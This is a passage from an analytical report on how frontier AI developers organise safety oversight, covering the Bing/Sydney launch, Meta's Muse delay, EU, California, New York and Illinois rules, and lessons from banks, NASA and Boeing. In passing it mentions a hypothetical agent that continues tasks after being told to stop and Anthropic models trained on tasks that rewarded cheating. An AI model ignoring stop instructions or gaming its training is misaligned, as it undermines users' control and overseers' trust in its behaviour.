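The earlier tests offer some support for Shaw's account. If Microsoft had been running chatbots in India for two years, OpenAI employees who heard about a strange one could have wrongly assumed it was GPT-4. Kokotajlo was also repeating what colleagues had told him. But Microsoft could have added a newer model to an existing test, so the start date does not rule out Kokotajlo's version.

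Rosie Campbell's trial testimony and the reported concerns of the directors who dismissed Altman support Kokotajlo's account. These people may all have heard the story from the same colleagues, so their accounts are not fully independent. It still seems more likely than not that Microsoft tested some version of GPT-4 there before the board had reviewed it.

Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" is puzzling, since Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. The companies may have begun joint reviews that year and formally set up the board later. Altman was telling OpenAI's directors about the safety board's approvals in the winter of 2022, so people at OpenAI seem to have used the name by then. It matters more whether Microsoft's managers thought a limited test with real users required approval from the board or its predecessor. They might have treated the test as an experiment and expected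 to seek approval only for the full release.

OpenAI also warned Microsoft about putting its early model into Bing because of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, but Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. This does not necessarily contradict Shaw's claim that reviewers approved the 2023 release, because a panel looking for severe risks could have accepted a chatbot that was merely strange and unpleasant.

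The launch soon embarrassed Microsoft. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, left the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled". Scott told Roose he was glad the conversation was "happening out in the open" because such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, had similarly argued that month that Microsoft could not build a perfect product in a laboratory and had to test it with people, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

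Scott was right that millions of users will try things a small group of testers would never think of. But Gupta had seen similar behaviour months earlier, in a test Microsoft ran to find such problems. Semafor's reporter found it "bewildering" that the company had missed some of the more obvious flaws, although she could forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts. Public testing improves safety only if someone reads the complaints and has the authority to delay the next stage.

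The CTO and a marketing executive made the same case for releasing early. In this launch, the reported warning came from OpenAI, which supplied the model and had its own reputation to protect. Microsoft would not have such a partner for a model it trained entirely by itself.

### Meta's delay of Muse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed on 15 September 2026 that the company had postponed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls Muse Meta's personal AI agent, though other reports call it a model. The difference matters because an agent can act on a user's behalf, so a flaw that would make a chatbot give a bad answer could make an agent send a private message to the wrong person.

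Zuckerberg was responding to Dario Amodei's call a few days earlier to slow AI development. Zuckerberg argued that each laboratory could slow down by itself when it needed to. He wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "as part of our day-to-day work", without first asking its rivals to wait. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post in full.

The delay probably put Meta at a disadvantage, since its competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. But Zuckerberg did not say when the launch was originally planned, what faults staff had found or who had asked for more time. He was also using the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown, which gave him a reason to present it favourably. The delay is good evidence that Meta's leaders will postpone a product, but it does little to show that the company's safety staff can make them do so.

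"Day-to-day work" could mean that product managers held Muse back through Meta's ordinary launch process without needing Zuckerberg to intervene, or that he made the decision himself and considered it routine. Safety staff would seem to have real influence over ordinary launches if managers made the decision, but if Zuckerberg made it, the staff might have succeeded only because he agreed with them.

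Zuckerberg argued more broadly that laboratories have an incentive to make their models safe, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and laboratories face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He predicted that trust and alignment would soon distinguish good agents from bad ones, and that any laboratory that neglected them would fall behind. If he is right, reporting lines matter less than they seem to, because a product chief who wants to beat the competition will also want safe models.

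That argument works best for faults that customers notice. People will stop using an agent that deletes their files, so a product chief has a strong reason to fix the fault. Customers have less reason to care about harm to others. An agent that follows instructions perfectly is also more useful to someone planning a fraud, and the victim does not choose which agent to buy. Legal liability should cover some of this harm, but only if the victim can prove what caused it and the company can pay.

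A rushed launch can also make money before anyone discovers a problem. Even when a company has a long-term interest in safety, one of its executives may care more about the next deadline. OpenAI had good reason to make GPT-4o trustworthy, but its safety teams could not get more time before the launch.

Zuckerberg also said that Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the company's AI laboratory, used independent evaluators and advisers "in several areas", which he did not list. He said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards AI systems that improve themselves. That commitment could restrain research leaders more than an advisory panel would, because it limits the chips available to them. But like OpenAI's 20% pledge to its Superalignment team, it is hard to check without published figures, and using computing power to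 serve customers does not necessarily make a model safer.

### More reviewers and less visible decisions

The extra departments in a large company help most with problems they already understand. Suppose a company wants to add an AI agent to its email service, and a privacy lawyer discovers that the agent sends the contents of messages to an outside contractor. She works for the general counsel, so she can object without worrying about her next pay review, and product managers are used to waiting for legal approval. A tester on the model team also finds that the agent sometimes continues a task after the user has told it to stop. The tester's boss wants to launch on Monday, and no law clearly forbids the behaviour. The company may well fix the privacy problem but release an agent that still sometimes ignores instructions to stop.

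Such a company has independent reviewers for privacy but not for the behaviour of its models. It could correct this by having its model testers report to a risk officer outside the technical organisation. Otherwise, adding more lawyers would do little to make the testers independent.

Large companies can also release the same model in several steps. They can try it with users in one country, offer a preview to developers, and add it to an app and then a search engine, often under different managers. The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Indian version of Bing were both partly about which of these steps counted as a release. If a company requires a safety review only before "release", a product manager can get a model to many people without one by calling the step something else. Microsoft's rule on downstream deployment was meant to address this, but it seems to have left room for argument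 about tests.

It is much harder to tell who made the decisions at these companies than at OpenAI under Murati. The published accounts do not name who decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, widen access to Bing or hold back Muse. Part of the reason may be that Musk's lawsuit and a series of leaks revealed a great deal about how OpenAI's executives treated one another, while accounts of the Google and Meta cases rely largely on what the companies chose to make public. Their internal rules may be clearer than they look from outside.

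But having more departments can also cause confusion. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Murati could check the lawyers' advice with one colleague. An executive at Google or Microsoft may need the agreement of several departments in different countries, and some departments may assume another has already checked the model.

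## What laws and codes require about responsibility for safety

OpenAI, Anthropic and the larger technology companies mostly chose for themselves who would manage their safety staff. Since 2025, European and American lawmakers have set rules for how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and a few of those rules concern who inside the company is responsible for it. The European rules on responsibility are the most detailed.

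### The EU's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly meaning risks of very large-scale harm. Because the Act leaves them much freedom in how to do this, the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. They finished its safety and security chapter in July 2025. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, they described the code as voluntary and the chapter as one way to comply.

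*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes who could hold each one.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the way the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from the models and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
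| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

The executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" if those activities could produce systemic risk. The chapter gives research and product development as examples. It suggests giving the job to a chief risk officer or a vice-president in charge of the safety framework.

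That sentence is part of a safe harbour, not a ban. Under the code, a company that follows all four descriptions in the table is presumed to have defined its responsibilities properly. A company that combines the roles can still argue that its arrangement suits its structure and the risks of its models, but it would have to make that case to the Commission's AI Office without the presumption.

The chapter also makes the heads of research and product responsible for the dangers of what they build. A company would not fit the description if it gave all responsibility for risk to either a separate safety department or the head of research.

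### A CTO and a vice-president under the code

Mira Murati left OpenAI before the code existed, but her old job shows how it would apply. As the executive in charge of research and products, she would have been an obvious owner of the risks from GPT-4o, but she could not also have been the executive who monitored them. To benefit from the presumption, OpenAI would have had to make another senior executive responsible for the risk assessments. The testers who wanted more time could then have taken their case to someone who was not about to present the model.

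That executive might still have lost the argument, because the chapter does not give the monitor a veto over releases. It requires the company to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and to leave a margin for error in its tests and safeguards. It does not specify which executive decides whether the risks are acceptable.

It is less clear whether a vice-president of research and safety, the post Mia Glaese has held at OpenAI since July 2026, could be the monitor under the safe harbour. She could not if she manages people who make models more capable. If her research teams work only on alignment, OpenAI could argue that their work reduces systemic risk and that the restriction does not apply to her. The same question would arise for Jared Kaplan at Anthropic if he is the monitor there, since he has been both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer.

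The monitor must belong to the company's executive management, but the chapter does not specify whom the monitor reports to. A vice-president who worked only on safety might therefore qualify even if the head of research set her pay. An official could object to that arrangement because the chapter lists "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk among its signs of a healthy risk culture. OpenAI could avoid the question by giving the monitoring job to an executive outside research.

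The chapter also requires signatories' management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing risk. The amounts must be appropriate to the risks. If executives refused a safety team's requests for chips, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment researchers, the team could cite this requirement. But the chapter sets no minimum, and long-term research on future models may not count as managing the risks of present ones.

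### What signing involves

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

Signatories accept ten commitments, the eighth of which covers responsibility. They also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The office may let a company acting in good faith send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the company has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe how it decided to proceed, including any part outsiders played.

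This could give European officials information that the public lacks. If OpenAI sold Astra in Europe, for example, its report to the AI Office should at least explain how OpenAI decided to release it. Companies need only give the public a summary, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. They do not have to report on models they never put on the market, so the rule would reveal less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld.

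The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

### California: a company must follow its own rules

American state laws give much less detail about who should do what. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

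Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

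The framework must describe the company's approach to "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out the rest of the framework. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not require the company to name a responsible executive or to separate safety from research.

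SB 53 requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a laboratory's framework says that an officer outside research must approve every release, and the laboratory launches a model without that approval, California's attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million. A competitor that had promised only to have "senior leaders" review each model could launch without such an officer's approval and not break the law. The first laboratory could also delete its rule, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have some incentive to promise little, since a vague framework is easier to follow.

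OpenAI's promises in its Frontier Governance Framework have legal force under this law. OpenAI could probably leave the post of head of Preparedness empty without breaking them, because it never promised that the person in that post would approve anything.

A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, amounting to 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer that just reaches the revenue threshold. The embarrassment of a lawsuit could hurt a company more than the payment, especially if the attorney general showed that executives had ignored a public safety promise.

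SB 53 helps safety staff more through its whistleblower rules than through its other provisions. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses. A tester who thinks the head of research is ignoring a danger therefore has a legally protected way to reach the board.

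The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting concerns to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee proves that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

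Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might therefore have no protection under this law for what they told outsiders, even if it covered their warnings to their managers.

### New York: a named person, then none

New York came closer to requiring a named person. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to designate senior compliance personnel in a published safety protocol. It also required an annual independent audit and prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

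Hochul had signed the Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments removed all of these provisions in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York now requires a framework very like California's, including a description of internal governance. The amendments also removed the Act's own protection for employees who report safety concerns, so New York's law is weaker than California's on that point.

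New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, listing certain owners and points of contact. A point of contact need not have any power over models, so this requirement falls well short of making an executive responsible for safety. But the office can write further rules, and Cooley notes that it may consider additional reporting requirements. It might use this power to find out who approves releases. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

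### Illinois: auditors will look at the officer's powers

Illinois's SB 315 requires the audit that New York had dropped. It passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in early July 2026. Most of the law applies from January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

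The auditor will report every year on whether the company has substantially complied. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules, according to a provision quoted in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's analysis.

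The word "empowerment" matters because a company could satisfy a rule about designation alone by giving someone a title. An auditor who has to judge empowerment can ask whether that person has enough staff, sees the test results in time and has ever delayed a launch. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to examine authority and resources, and suggests that companies might appoint a chief AI safety officer or the equivalent. This is only advice to clients, so a company could still give the job to its head of research.

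SB 315 requires the auditor to be independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and few firms know both auditing and frontier models. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Outsiders could then learn something about how much power the developer's safety officer has, if that part isn't redacted.

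The audit requirement might not survive until 2028. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thought the requirement made Illinois's law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's or New York's. The Illinois law also lets companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead, if one is created and the state accepts it.

### The White House accord

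President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord sets out four layers of protection: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

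The accord does not specify who should manage the internal team, so a company could put it under the head of research. The board committee could matter more. It would "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the teams reported directly to the directors, rather than through management as at OpenAI, executives would find it harder to soften an unwelcome result before it reached the directors.

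Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not specify what auditors must test.

### Legal force and practical effect

| Text | Names a responsible person? | Separates safety from research and products? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety and security chapter | Describes who could hold each role | Yes, for the monitoring executive, as one way to comply | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and enforceable since August 2026 |
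| California's SB 53 | No | No; the company describes its governance and must follow its framework | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No; the 2026 amendments removed this | No; the company describes its governance | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, but auditors assess the senior staff responsible | No; only the auditor must be independent | Binding from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
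| White House accord | No; it calls for a team and a board committee | No; only the auditor and the committee must be independent | Voluntary and unenforceable |

There is little evidence so far that these laws and codes have changed who manages safety at any frontier developer. Anthropic moved the Responsible Scaling Officer's job from its CTO to someone else in October 2024, before the code or any of the state laws existed. OpenAI set up its board's safety committee that year. The company's clearest response to the new laws was its Frontier Governance Framework, which records procedures but did not move the safety teams.

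Although OpenAI had signed the code, it put its safety teams under research in July 2026, which went in the opposite direction from the EU chapter. The move came about a year after the code appeared and a few weeks before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. OpenAI may have a separate monitoring executive whom it has not publicised, or it may think its arrangement complies in another way.

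The accord may produce the first visible changes. On 3 December 2026 the signatories met Trump administration officials and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

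OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety, and OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models in November. Unless the White House insists on new bodies, both companies could probably meet much of the accord by giving existing groups extra duties. A company with four weeks to form its internal team would probably also recruit from its current safety staff, who might keep their present managers.

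## Should safety teams report to the executive who ships?

The EU's code of practice favours placing risk monitoring outside research and products, while OpenAI has put its safety teams under its research chief. There are good arguments for both arrangements, and most depend on how executives behave when an objection threatens a launch they want.

### The case for independence

Supporters of independent safety teams argue that an executive whose career depends on launches will take the teams' objections less seriously than they deserve and will control what the chief executive and board hear about them. They add that the executive can deny the teams the staff and computing power they need to find more problems.

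The claim about objections does not assume dishonesty. A delay sets the executive back immediately, while a dangerous model may never hurt anyone, and if it does, the victims will mostly be strangers. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who build a model often run many of the tests on it during training. Because they want to release it quickly, they could play down worrying results without realising it. If a model scores slightly above a danger threshold, its builders can blame a faulty question and ask for reruns until the score falls below it.

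The executive also has reasons to listen. As Schuett points out, Alphabet's shares fell 9%, or about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A company can strengthen such incentives without moving the safety team, as OpenAI did when it held the leaders of large training runs accountable for their safety arguments in performance reviews. An engineer who has worked beside a tester for a year also knows whether her warnings are usually right, whereas a risk officer from another department may be heard politely and then ignored.

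Like Mark Zuckerberg's argument about competition, this reply is more convincing for embarrassing faults than for rare disasters. If a model helps someone build a weapon two years after its release, the executive who launched it may have changed jobs by then.

The claim about information matters most for the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for what they know, and executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A safety team under a research chief normally reports its findings through that chief, who can shorten or delay them before they reach the board.

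But an independent risk officer can also be poorly informed. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes a criticism of bank risk departments, that the people checking a business may not recognise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Embedded safety staff can hear about an odd training result weeks before anyone writes a report. An executive who ships products can also be a source of information for the board. Much of the OpenAI directors' evidence against Sam Altman in 2023 came from Mira Murati, who ran both research and products.

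Directors can't count on every executive to do that. But they could require safety staff to send test results directly to the board, whoever their manager is. This would be much simpler than a reorganisation and would deal with a good part of the problem, although staff might still write cautiously if the research chief set their pay.

The claim about resources is the hardest to answer. Chips are scarce and every team is sometimes refused them, so an executive can weaken a safety team by denying it chips, without rejecting any of its findings. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this problem even though it was outside the product organisation, so a separate reporting line does little good unless the team also has its own budget.

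Defenders of integration can reply that a safety team inside a large technical organisation can borrow people from other teams. Anthropic did this with its product engineers in spring 2026, faster than a small independent department could have hired engineers. But this help depends on managers agreeing that there is an emergency, which they don't do in the hard cases.

### What an embedded team can change

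Blocking a release is a late and rather crude way to make a model safe. By then the company has paid for the training, and removing a bad behavior from the finished model may be slow or not work. Safety staff who get involved earlier can change the training data, tasks and rewards. This was much of why Mark Chen brought OpenAI's safety teams into research.

Anthropic's clean-up of training tasks that rewarded cheating is a good example of the limits of outside review. An outside reviewer who tested only the finished model might have caught it cheating, but would have struggled to trace the behaviour to a particular task and could have done little about it except recommend a delay.

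Integration may also make it easier to staff safety teams with experts. Critics have complained that staff in bank risk departments often lack the skills to challenge the traders and lenders they oversee. The gap could easily be worse at an AI laboratory, where few people understand the newest training methods and many of those people want to work on models. An independent department would have to persuade some of them to check other people's work instead.

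The same critics warned that risk staff who work too closely with the people making the profits can adopt their attitude to risk. This could happen without any pressure from above. A tester who has spent four months helping to fix a model knows it better than an outsider would, but she may also feel that it is partly hers, judge its remaining faults more kindly, and be less willing to say that it isn't ready.

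### An example with invented numbers

Whether integration or independence stops more flaws depends on how many a team finds and how often executives act on its findings. Suppose a new model has 100 serious flaws (all the numbers here are invented).

| Arrangement | Flaws found | Findings that executives act on | Flaws stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Outside team | 50 | 90% | 45 |
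| Embedded team with a little more influence | 80 | 60% | 48 |

The outside team does better than the first embedded team despite missing half of the flaws. But a small increase in the embedded team's influence reverses the result. At these detection rates, the embedded team does better whenever executives act on more than about 56% of what it finds.

No developer discussed here has published either quantity, so outsiders can't tell which row describes it. A company could estimate the share of findings it acts on by recording every objection and what happened next. Detection is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the missed flaws. To estimate it, the company could plant known faults in test versions of a model, without telling the testers, and count how many the testers find.

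The example also treats every flaw alike. Suppose 10 of the 100 flaws would take months to fix and the rest only a few days each. An executive who acts on half of the embedded team's findings might choose only the quick fixes, so the 40 flaws stopped would all be quick to fix and the 10 slow ones would reach customers. An outside team that stopped fewer flaws in total could still prevent more harm. On the other hand, the table leaves out false alarms. Executives who act on 90% of an outside team's objections will also delay some safe models.

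A company could combine arrangements from the table by keeping the embedded team and letting an officer outside research review the findings that executives rejected. If the officer upheld half of those 40 findings, the company would stop 60 flaws, more than under any single arrangement. But the testers would have to be willing to appeal against their own manager, and some would worry about their next pay review.

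### Chief risk officers in the banking crisis

The closest statistical evidence comes from banks. A bank's chief risk officer checks whether its loans and investments could lose more than the bank can afford, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested many of these officers at once.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied up to 372 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns and return on equity (profit as a proportion of the shareholders' money in the bank) than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else in the company. More familiar features of corporate governance, such as the board's independence, mostly had no significant relationship with performance, and some had a negative one.

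This association may not be causal. A cautious board might both want to hear from the risk officer directly and steer the bank away from bad loans. The reporting line would then reflect the board's caution and might have little effect of its own.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, dealt with this problem more thoroughly. They collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) organised risk management, and used it to build an index of the strength of each company's risk controls. Companies that scored high in 2006 had lower downside risk during the crisis. They also followed companies from 2000 to 2008, allowing for size, profitability and the chief executive's pay incentives. They compared each company with itself in other years, so lasting differences in caution between companies could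 not explain the result. They also tried to allow for the possibility that a company's level of risk had shaped its controls.

In a later version with data from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that companies with higher index scores in one period had less "tail risk" (the danger of rare but very large losses) afterwards. High scorers before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. This is stronger evidence that risk controls made a difference than the study of 372 banks provides, but weaker evidence about reporting lines, because the index combined the strength of risk management with its independence. Its effect could have come largely from more capable or more senior risk staff.

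Together, the two studies give moderately good support for a strong risk officer with a direct line to the board. They are a weaker guide to OpenAI's decision about who would manage whole teams of testers and researchers, because Aebi and colleagues studied where one senior officer reported. Neither study shows whether the people who assess individual loans should work for the head of lending, which would be a closer comparison.

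A bank's profits and share price are reasonable measures of its risk officer's work, because bad loans eventually hurt the bank that made them. But a model could help criminals attack a hospital without doing much damage to its developer's shares. Banks also have decades of records on how often borrowers default, while an AI risk officer may have to judge a kind of attack that has never happened.

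### NASA after Columbia

NASA reconsidered its reporting lines after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore affect their judgement without anyone intending it. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. This authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

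NASA set up an authority of this kind and later reorganised it. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and no more crews died. This is weak evidence that the authority made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more safely with no changes. It also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, so any improvement cannot be credited to the authority alone.

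The investigators' explanation still applies well to AI developers. When the GPT-4o testers wanted more time, they had to ask an executive who was responsible for the launch. A technical authority modeled on NASA's would not have been responsible for the launch and could have refused to waive the unfinished tests.

Such an authority needs clear requirements to enforce. NASA's engineers had detailed specifications for the shuttle, while OpenAI was still working out what protections a Critical model needed when it declared Astra Critical. If the standard is vague, people disputing a waiver end up arguing about what the rule means. NASA also had no rival about to launch a competing shuttle, so it could accept delays more easily than a commercial laboratory.

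### Boeing after the 737 Max crashes

Boeing changed its engineers' reporting lines after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people. Most engineers had reported to the managers of aircraft programmes or other business units. In September 2019, Boeing announced that they would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a safety organisation with a reporting line to a committee of the board.

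In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 in flight. Investigators concluded that four bolts were missing because workers at Boeing's factory had not put them back. The accident shows that reorganising engineers can leave serious problems elsewhere in a company unfixed. It does not show that the new reporting lines failed, because they were not designed to fix the poor factory work and record-keeping that mainly caused the accident.

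A more useful report came the following month from an expert panel for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The panel, which drew on more than 250 interviews, found that a restructuring at Boeing had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against the employees who approve aircraft on the regulator's behalf. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings the company uses to decide whom to furlough.

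That finding supports the argument for independence and shows that telling testers they are independent does little good if the executive whose model they criticise still influences their salaries. But the panel's evidence concerned the opportunity for retaliation and did not measure how many more faults employees reported after the change.

In 2019, Boeing had its engineers report to a technical chief instead of the people selling and delivering aircraft. This arrangement also did not completely separate safety from technical work. OpenAI's safety teams are in a somewhat similar position when they object to a product launch, but not when they object to training a new model, because that is Chen's own project.

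### Builders, risk officers and auditors

In a 2022 paper, Schuett proposed an arrangement that would keep much of the benefit of both integration and independence. It adapts the "three lines of defence", a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is common in finance and aviation. The people who build a product manage its risks, a risk department advises and challenges them, and internal auditors tell the board whether both groups are doing their jobs properly.

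Schuett would make an AI company's product or research executives, such as the CTO or chief scientific officer, ultimately responsible for managing their models' risks. A chief risk officer would lead the people who challenge those executives. He advised against giving that job to existing technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as risk managers. Alignment researchers could therefore stay with the people who train models, while an officer elsewhere in the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

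Schuett admitted that there was little evidence for the model, and he could not find any high-quality studies of whether it reduced risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations used it, but companies often copy one another without checking whether a practice works. The model had also failed to prevent past scandals and crises, although the companies involved may have applied it badly. Some critics thought that several layers of checking gave a false sense of security, because each group could assume that another had caught the problem.

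The evidence for internal audit is slightly better, but still thin. Schuett cited a survey of the heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Managers' impressions are a weak measure of risk, particularly when they have just spent several weeks working to satisfy an auditor.

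In his 2023 paper, Schuett explained that a board might want auditors as well as a risk officer because the risk officer tells directors how dangerous a model is, and the head of audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. Employees could also bring them concerns that a research chief had dismissed. Schuett warned that audits would slow decisions and that executives might find informal ways to influence the auditors. Few people knew both auditing and AI, and no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team at the time.

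*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. Gomez and colleagues judged that audits of decision-making would be the cheapest and least disruptive. They also expected these audits to stay accurate for longest, because rules about who can approve a release change less often than models do. They relied on reasoning for these judgements because they had no audited AI companies to compare.

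An audit of decision-making could also supply some of the numbers missing from the worked example. Auditors could follow a sample of objections from the tester who raised them to the executive who decided, and report how many led to a change. They would need to interview staff and read internal messages, which would make leaks more likely. Gomez and colleagues suggested combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, so that the company could limit who saw its most sensitive material. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers covered governance yet.

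### Expert opinion

Experts broadly favor independent risk functions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey on what AI laboratories should do. The survey went to 92 people from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied.

| Proposal | Respondents who agreed | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
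| An internal audit team independent of senior management | 86.3% | 51 |
| At least two people to make critical decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| A risk committee of the board | 81.1% | 37 |
| A chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |

Support for a chief risk officer was high, but slightly below the survey's average of 85.2% agreement across 50 practices. This was mainly because about a tenth of those who answered said they did not know; only one person disagreed. Schuett and colleagues thought that the abstract wording had probably increased agreement. A chief risk officer is easier to support when the proposal does not specify which of the research chief's powers the officer would take.

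The survey had no questions about where safety teams should report or why respondents held their views. About half of the respondents worked at AI laboratories, and the researchers drew some of their invitees from people they already knew. The results are therefore good evidence that these proposals were respectable among specialists in 2023, but little evidence about whether safety testers should work for the head of research.

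### What ratings can observe

Outside organisations also rate developers' arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

The scores for independent oversight were especially low. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic got 75% because its framework described a similar post in detail, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues complained that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

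The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about governance and accountability. The table shows four companies' governance grades and one of the recommendations the institute made to each.

| Company | Governance grade | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Reverse its retreat from commitments to pause |
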